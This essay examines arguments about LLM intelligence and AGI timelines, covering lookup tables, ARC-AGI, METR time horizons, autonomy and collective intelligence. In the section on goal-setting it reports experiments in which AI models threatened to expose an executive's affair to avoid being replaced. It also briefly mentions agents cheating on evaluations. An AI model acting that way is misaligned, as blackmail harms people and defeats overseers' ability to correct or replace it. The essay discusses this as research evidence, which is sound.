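The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent, because a large enough look-up table could handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

The best-known version of the table comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981. Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The machine works like this:

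1. The user types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence.
3. It picks one at random and prints the next sentence.
4. When the user replies, it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, and repeats the process.

The machine will answer sensibly whatever the user types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever joke, a programmer thought of that joke. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He rules out only certain processes, so he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

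An obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. If a question is 20 words long and the questioner has ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible questions. Even with one-byte answers, the table would fill 100 million terabytes, while a model with a trillion two-byte weights fills two terabytes. Covering a conversation with two such questions would take 10⁴⁰ entries. An LLM that answers new questions well therefore can't be storing a separate answer for each possible question, and must use something that applies to many questions at once.

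The computer scientist Scott Aaronson develops this point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He generously allows 10²⁰ bits for a conversation long enough to convince someone that they are talking to a conscious being. The number of possible conversations would then have about 30 billion billion digits. Physics seems to limit any observable process to about 10¹²² bits, so the table is finite but can't exist. Aaronson describes critics of such thought experiments who argue that a compact program that gave the same answers would have to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. He finds their argument interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency is what makes something a mind.

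Maudlin calls the size of the table "true but beside the point", since his argument was only about what intelligence means. He adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system that gives mostly good answers can fit inside the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Maudlin's better argument is that we should use everything we know about a system. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know someone has been stocking the shelves with convincing fakes.

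Block's table refutes the definition of intelligence as behaviour. But Chen and colleagues mostly treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the table hardly weakens that evidence because it would be impossible to build. If something gives good answers to millions of new questions, we can be sure it isn't Block's table.

The reply about size also has a limit. Many compact systems, possibly including a pigeon's brain, don't reason with concepts. Ruling out a lookup table therefore doesn't establish how abstract the shortcuts inside an LLM are.

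### What a timeline needs to know

Aaronson separates the question of whether a program that passed every test would really have a mind from the question of whether anyone could write such a program. A similar separation helps with AGI timelines, which require predicting what a system will be able to do but not deciding whether it is intelligent. If Block's table could do all of an accountant's work, the accountant's employer would not care that the table wasn't intelligent. Similarly, *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) proposes asking whether a model's reasoning is human-level instead of whether it is humanlike.

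A forecaster still has reason to care about the process, because it affects what will happen in new situations. Block describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. No record of the moves would reveal this, but anyone who knew the method could predict that Jones would play far worse against a single opponent.

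Mitchell describes a neural network, reported by researchers in 2018, that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. This pattern was real in the network's data but would be of no use on a patient's own snapshots. A forecaster can therefore treat the claim that AI does "only pattern recognition" as a prediction that it will fail when the misleading clue is absent.

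### Irrelevant details and intended rules

Researchers at Apple tested this prediction by adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one that Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A solver relying on the pattern that numbers after "but" usually need subtracting will get 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

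This is fairly good evidence that those models often relied on the form of a problem. It isn't conclusive, because school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, and a pupil might also subtract the five, assuming the teacher included it for a reason. Testing people on the same problems would show how much of the drop is specific to machines.

The result also comes from an earlier generation of models. The closest recent evidence is the inconsistency across variants in *Humanity's First Exam*, which came mostly from mistakes about pictures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes humanlike behaviour in LLMs as often brittle under small changes, and notes a gap between what models write and what they do as agents. A failure that appears whenever someone adds an irrelevant number is more informative than the isolated mistakes that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discount,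 because it shows how the system was getting its answers.

Another approach is to check the rule as well as the answer. ConceptARC, a benchmark Mitchell helped create, does this with puzzles in the format of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups its puzzles around simple concepts such as "inside" and "on top of", so testers can see whether someone who solves one puzzle about a concept can solve others.

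Suppose every example contains a large red shape and a small blue one, and only the red shape remains in the output. The designer's rule might be "keep the largest shape", but "keep the red shape" fits just as well. If the test grid also has a large red shape and a small blue one, both rules give the right answer. Testers can find out which rule the solver used by making the blue shape larger or by asking the solver to state the rule.

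Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked reasoning models to state their rules. On text grids, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. On image grids, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the right rule and failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overrate their reasoning on text and underrate it on images. However, the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer.

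### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet designed the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make memorisation useless. Each task has its own rule and few examples, and solving it requires only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews the results. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. LLMs that only predicted text did badly even as they got larger. Scores rose in 2024, when contestants began training their models further on the examples in each task and OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

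ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first set. That April, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while ordinary people averaged 60%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cited scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 and above 90% on many exam subjects as evidence that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

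The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of the gains on both sets came from training on ARC or similar puzzles. ARC's files represent colours as numbers. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's code, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A developer could also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a supposedly new one might closely resemble one the model had trained on.

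ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, not even about how to win, and has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together.

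Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people new to the game. This penalises a machine that tries everything. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that a 2025 preview had counted completed levels and used the number of actions only to break ties.

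In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. These figures are from ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

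The setup matters because a model plays through a long series of separate requests. Suppose the model works out on move 12 that touching a blue tile opens a door. If the software discards this reasoning before move 13, the model has to work out the rule again from the record of the game, and may get it wrong or waste moves checking it. Keeping the reasoning had already made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra.

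The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between models, but a forecaster interested in what AI can do should give more weight to the 100%, because a company that wanted work done would use whatever setup worked best. Keeping its own notes gives a model no information about the game that it hasn't already discovered. Even the standard scores are far above those of March, so progress has been rapid without the adapted software too.

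Developers may have trained their models on thousands of homemade games in the meantime, which would make the scores weaker evidence that the models can handle anything new. But a system that has practised on other games and then works out an unfamiliar one as efficiently as a person still finds and applies a new rule, as the definition of conceptual reasoning requires. People also come to these games after years of handling objects and playing other games. We know less about whether the ability carries over from games to something like the unwritten procedures of an office.

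### Mathematics and physics in 2026

In mathematics and physics, a problem can be new to everybody. At the start of 2026, sceptics could still play down AI's results in these fields. AI had solved several of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed this to a rapid search through existing techniques, citing the mathematician Terence Tao. A research paper quoted on Leiter Reports was similarly cautious about its own AI-assisted solutions, saying that several earlier ones had turned out to be in the literature already and that the right expert could easily have found any of the new ones.

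That explanation became much less convincing during the year. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. With 50 problems, that result is consistent with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. A system that copied the look of human work would have no obvious way to correct errors in that work.

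A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. No earlier proof existed for a model to reproduce from its training data. Nor was there an earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which was solved in September.

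Human mathematicians build proofs from known ideas, and the difficulty lies in finding a combination that works. AI's route to these results can also be described as recombining known ideas, but if "recombining" covers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster can't use that description to infer what a system can't do. By Chen and colleagues' standards, these proofs are also strong evidence for the highest tier, which they hadn't relied on in February.

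On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the goal of understanding. A person who solves a famous problem usually develops ideas that others can learn from, but a machine's proof might be correct and still leave mathematicians with few new ideas.

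The medallists' complaint is about what mathematicians gain from a proof, so it is not evidence that the machine lacked concepts. Researchers could test the machine's understanding separately by asking it which step of a proof would fail without a certain assumption, or whether the central idea would work on a related problem. Someone who had only the text of the proof would struggle to answer either question.

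### What remains of "only pattern recognition"

The phrase covers several claims, and the results of 2026 affect them differently:

| Claim about LLMs | After the results of 2026 |
|---|---|
| They retrieve stored answers | Refuted by the unpublished physics problems and the new proofs |
| They can't discover anything new and correct | Refuted by the new proofs |
| They can't work out an unfamiliar rule | Refuted for small games by ARC-AGI-3 |
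| They sometimes get the right answer from the wrong rule | Still supported, so success on one version of a task may not carry over |
| They reason well only in fields with checkable answers | Open |
| They don't understand as people do | Untouched |

The claim about human understanding may well be true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul that LLMs have only "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions without the grounded concepts that people have. Someone could hold this view and still expect AI to do every job by 2030. The view affects a timeline only if its proponents can name a task that can't be done with instrumental knowledge.

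People who say that LLMs "only" recognise patterns assume that recognising patterns can't add up to reasoning. Hector Zenil, who led the development of an intelligence test for LLMs, says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* that he started out somewhere between the people who call LLMs parrots and those who think pattern matching and more data are enough. He now thinks the second group is "more right than I believed at the beginning".

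The claim about checkable answers is the most important remaining one for timelines. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. A physics calculation has a definite result, a computer can check a formal proof, and a game ends when the player wins. The most impressive results of 2026 all come from fields like these, as the Foundation would expect. The Foundation goes too far in saying that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, since a good lawyer may not know what to do in a chemistry lab. But people do learn to make sound judgements in fields where nobody can check the answers.

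In law, for example, the philosopher Brian Leiter reports research that finds LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. His explanation is that LLMs train on judges' published opinions, which give formal legal reasons but leave out other reasons that influenced the judges, such as their views on economic policy.

One commenter attributed this mistake to ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A brilliant person who had learned the law only from published opinions would probably make it too. If so, the model doesn't need a new ability to form concepts, and might improve once it could learn from what judges say in private or how their cases turn out. Another commenter suggested that models could practise in simulated courts. When AI matches judges would then depend on when somebody supplies that experience, and courts give feedback much more slowly than a computer checking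 a proof.

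## Autonomy

Some critics accept that AI can reason but say that it lacks autonomy. The word covers at least three different things:

- **Working unaided** means finishing a long task without help from a person.
- **Setting goals** means choosing what to aim for, and changing the aim when circumstances change.
- **Self-maintenance** means keeping oneself going, as living things do by finding food and repairing damage.

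A dishwasher works unaided for two hours but doesn't set its own goals. A bacterium maintains itself better than any robot. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system's continual production of its own parts "autopoiesis", and thought this made it alive.

Arguments about general intelligence often start with one sense of autonomy and end with another. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) writes that models this dependent on humans "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". But a system can escape control even if people chose all its goals, as a computer virus can.

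### Who frames the problem

Roitblat's main argument is about who does the hardest part of the work:

1. A general intelligence can handle the full range of problems that people handle.
2. Many of these problems are ill-structured, so someone has to frame them before anyone can solve them.
3. When AI appears to solve such a problem, people have already framed it.
4. So current AI isn't generally intelligent, and won't be until it can frame problems itself.

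A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a definite starting point, a set of allowed moves and a test for whether a solution is correct. Climate change has none of these, and much of the difficulty is deciding whether to emit less carbon, remove it from the air or build flood barriers.

Solving even a well-defined puzzle can depend on how someone frames it. In one example, two opposite corners are cut off a chequerboard, and the goal is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person might notice that both missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible, and the same reasoning works on a board of any size.

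Roitblat calls AI's reliance on human framing "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, from the number of layers in the network to the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, adjusting its parameters. He also describes a study in which a language model diagnosed patients better than doctors, even doctors who could use the model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat attributes the whole difference to the prompt.

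Most of the 17 items are weak support for his argument. People didn't design their own brains or choose their first language, and nobody counts this against their intelligence. Adjusting parameters also contributes more than it sounds, because it produces whatever procedures the model uses, much as changes in gene frequencies produced the eye. The items that do support the argument are choosing the problem, writing the prompt and deciding what counts as success, since a person at work often has to do all three.

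Roitblat also predicted that models could report known insights but couldn't solve an insight problem without a known answer. The new proofs of 2026 make this prediction very hard to defend. They don't test framing, though, since mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely. The best models' high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of framing, because the player has to work out the goal of each game. But the games still have a few fixed controls and a definite way to win.

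Framing a problem doesn't require choosing one's own ultimate goals. A hospital manager told to cut waiting times didn't choose that aim, but still has to decide whether the problem is staffing, beds or paperwork, and how to tell if things are improving. Roitblat's argument therefore requires an AI that can turn a vague aim into specific ones. This takes more autonomy than working unaided, but less than choosing ultimate goals.

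### An agenda of one's own

In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) seem to hold that general intelligence requires more than autonomy. They call an agent autonomous if it acts to pursue its own agenda, cognitive if it can think about things beyond what it is currently sensing, as in planning, and intentional if it can connect its internal representations to things in the world.

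Kugele and Franklin's examples show that an agent can have an agenda without setting goals. It needs only to prefer some situations to others and to choose actions that tend to bring them about. They count programs trained by reinforcement learning as autonomous, even though a programmer decides what earns a reward. Some of these programs have an explicit agenda because they estimate how good each situation is. Others have an implicit one because they learn only which actions work. By this standard, DeepMind's Frostbite program was autonomous, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to finish coding tasks probably is too. If so, the autonomy condition is not an obstacle to AGI.

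A stricter condition would need a better argument than theirs. They observe that reduced autonomy in people can appear as a loss of interest in activities, an inability to focus or involuntary movements, and infer that general intelligence requires some autonomy. These disorders make it harder for people to use their abilities, but a mathematician who has lost all interest in mathematics may still be able to answer a hard question about it.

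### The oracle

That mathematician resembles the Oracle of Delphi as Chen and colleagues describe it in *Nature*, something that gives accurate answers only when asked. They compare a language model to this oracle and say that "intelligence does not require autonomy", though they accept that current models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts them.

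In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that this is too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires transferring knowledge between fields, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. If so, an oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Story's objection is about bodies, but it also applies to autonomy. Running a research project for a year is a cognitive task, and a system that can't do it falls short of their definition.

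Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence doesn't require acting on goals unasked. Suppose an oracle could answer any question well, including "What should this company do next, given what happened yesterday?" A simple program could ask it that every morning and carry out the answer. The combined system would form new goals and adapt them, though the program would have added almost no intelligence. An oracle that answered that question badly would lack the ability Conner describes, however good it was at physics. So general intelligence may still require the ability to set sensible goals.

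Conner also suggests that, if this condition is correct, language models can't become generally intelligent even in principle. That doesn't follow, because developers can run a model that waits for prompts inside software that keeps prompting it. Researchers can then test whether it adapts well.

None of these arguments depends on self-maintenance. Chen and colleagues point out that we would call a brain in a vat intelligent even though someone else has to keep it alive. Self-maintenance matters more for safety, and is close to one of Toner's milestones, AI that could do without humans.

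### Autonomy as a separate axis

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind, separates what a system can do from how much people let it do alone. It classifies capability by how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, which rises from AI as a tool to a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people can choose a lower one. A hospital could use a system that reads scans better than any radiologist and still require a radiologist to sign every report.

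A forecaster can give one date for when AI will be able to do a job and another for when employers will let it do the job alone. A new law might delay the second date by ten years without affecting the first.

Autonomy is separate from capability only when it means permission to work unaided. The ability to work unaided is itself a capability, because an agent that loses track of its task after an hour can't do a week's work however much freedom it has. The four-axis version of Epoch's index treats it as one by giving agentic skills their own axis. OpenAI's charter mixes permission and ability, because "highly autonomous" could describe what a system can do or what its owners allow.

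### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of working unaided is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.
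2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(H/t))

- t is the time the task takes a human expert.
- H is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
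- σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's index.

If H is 10 hours and β is 0.7, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task, an 80% chance on a 2.5-hour task and a 20% chance on a 40-hour task. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap grows as β gets smaller.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon might take two or three hours to finish a task that takes a person ten. Solving a thousand one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

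The best models have reached the limit of what the time-horizon measure can handle. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already thought that forecast was much too cautious. METR warned in May, when it added a preview of Claude Mythos, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One reason is that it had few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite took eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those.

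This affects estimates of the time horizon's level more than estimates of its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Taking account of people who failed a task raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the original method ignores how long those people would have needed.

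Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This casts some doubt on the early part of the trend. It matters less for today's models, because the relationship between length and difficulty was close to regular for longer tasks.

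### Longer and messier work

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, asks agents to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and lets them code unaided for weeks. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, which is strong evidence that AI can keep a long project going. But the original program already determines what the copy should do, so the agent has to do very little to frame the problem.

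The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gives agents paid freelance projects such as product animations, architectural plans and video editing. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At release, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models, but METR's time horizon for the best models was already over two hours when the index was released. Agents that did well on clean software tasks were failing nearly all of this less tidy work, partly because it needed visual skills as well as persistence.

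METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

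### AI companies' own research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does unaided. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, the company published results for work that its employees had assigned. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

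An agent that works unaided for hours may still need someone to check its work, so a 46% success rate can save less than 46% of a researcher's time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of around 30%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal figures with time horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

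This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over. METR agrees, and says its tasks are much cleaner than most work. But an 80% horizon can be misleading for messy work. If a quarter of the tasks of every length are impossible as described, no agent could succeed on 80% of them at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of two to four hours suggests that success there falls slowly with length, so something other than length must cause many of the failures. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. That would matter more for timelines, but four months at one company is too little to establish a trend.

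Similarly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said that people remained involved even as some parts became automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

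The share of changes that need a human, 88%, doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If every change takes the same effort and AI does the other 12% instantly, the work goes only about 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). If AI also halves the human effort on the remaining 88%, the work goes about 2.3 times as fast, but the share is still 88%.

In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, which attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI's contribution may have grown quickly after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu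 may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The report is better evidence because it was based on the lab's measurements.

Anthropic may be further ahead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times around METR's estimate that the company is progressing twice as fast as before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap between the two companies is real.

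### Evidence about setting goals

All of these measures start after a person has chosen the task, so they are weak evidence of whether AI can set goals. METR came closest to testing this directly when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Yet METR rated the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is fast progress on the skill Roitblat says is missing, though it covers only one kind of task and relies on one organisation's judgement.

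Having goals that nobody assigned is different from choosing useful ones. On Daily Nous, one commenter suggested that AI had already done this in experiments where it appeared to blackmail people. Another replied that chatbots only produce text that resembles their training data. In experiments of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025, models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many threatened to reveal the affair. The reply about text is weak because an agent acts by writing text, and a threatening email is still a threat. But the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways to avoid replacement. To show that a model had a lasting goal of its own, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same end in many unrelated situations, including ones that don't suggest a familiar story.

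Developers also have little reason to build systems that choose their own ultimate goals, since customers want AI to pursue the goals they give it. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and intends to have people supervise that system too.

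## Cooperation

People rarely work unaided either. A surgeon relies on nurses and an anaesthetist, and on techniques that other surgeons spent two centuries working out. This suggests an objection to comparing one AI system with one person:

1. People learn most of what they can do from other people.
2. They divide up work that nobody could do alone, and they correct one another's mistakes.
3. So the abilities we call "human-level" are largely the product of groups.
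4. So a machine won't have humanlike general intelligence until it can take part in a group, or replace one.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective.

The first premise is hard to deny. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him. The explorers weren't less intelligent than their hosts, but they hadn't grown up learning what to eat there and how to prepare it.

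An ability that comes from a group can still belong to an individual. An engineer stranded on an island can do calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore reasonably compare AI with a well-educated adult and take the education for granted. The second premise is a better reason to think about groups. Nobody can build an airliner alone, so a definition of AGI that covers everything people do includes work that only organisations do. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that AI companies' definitions leave open whether "human" means the best person at each task, a random person, an average or all of humanity.

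### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

The cultural intelligence hypothesis, a theory of how people came to depend on groups, holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in social skills that appear early in childhood and let children learn what their group knows. On this view, all other distinctively human abilities, including mathematics, develop later through those skills. The rival hypothesis is that humans just have more general intelligence than other apes.

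*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the two hypotheses against each other. If humans have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, children too young for school should be ahead only on social tasks. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. Social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and using a person's cues to find a reward.

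| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The cultural hypothesis predicts this pattern, and chimpanzees were far better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%). But much of the social gap comes from social learning, which makes up a third of the social score and which the researchers measured with only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues also mention another explanation. The children were better at the causality tasks that didn't involve using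 a tool, so humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) makes the more serious criticism that this experiment and others like it compared groups that differed in much more than species. Only the apes were in cages. They were 3 to 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, while the children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the two apes raised by people in a human environment did about as well as the children.

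The chimpanzees kept up with the children on physical tasks but not on social ones. Differences in the setting can't easily explain this, since the cages and the ages were the same for both kinds of task. The children's lifelong practice with human gestures can, because it would help only on the social tasks. So the experiment is fairly weak evidence that evolution gave humans special social skills. This criticism does little to weaken the argument about groups, though. If apes raised among people acquire some of these skills, that is more evidence that a mind's abilities depend on the others around it.

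Another version of the hypothesis predicts that a species with more chances to learn from others will also evolve to be better at learning alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports that zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, whose species is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. A comparison of two species can't rule out other causes, but this result is a reason not to treat social and general intelligence as alternatives.

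### Agents tested alone

Definitions of AGI seldom mention cooperation. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find two kinds of individualism in them. One is the assumption that intelligence belongs to a single person or system. The other is the practice of testing each agent by itself, as Chollet and *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, largely do. *Unsocial Intelligence* doesn't count how many definitions share these features, and it names exceptions, such as Bostrom, who holds that intelligence could belong to firms, academic communities or even humankind.

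Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this as a choice about what is worth building, and they think a field that aimed at collective intelligence would probably produce very different systems. Forecasters have a more practical reason to care, because if AI systems will mostly work in teams, scores from agents working alone could be too high or too low.

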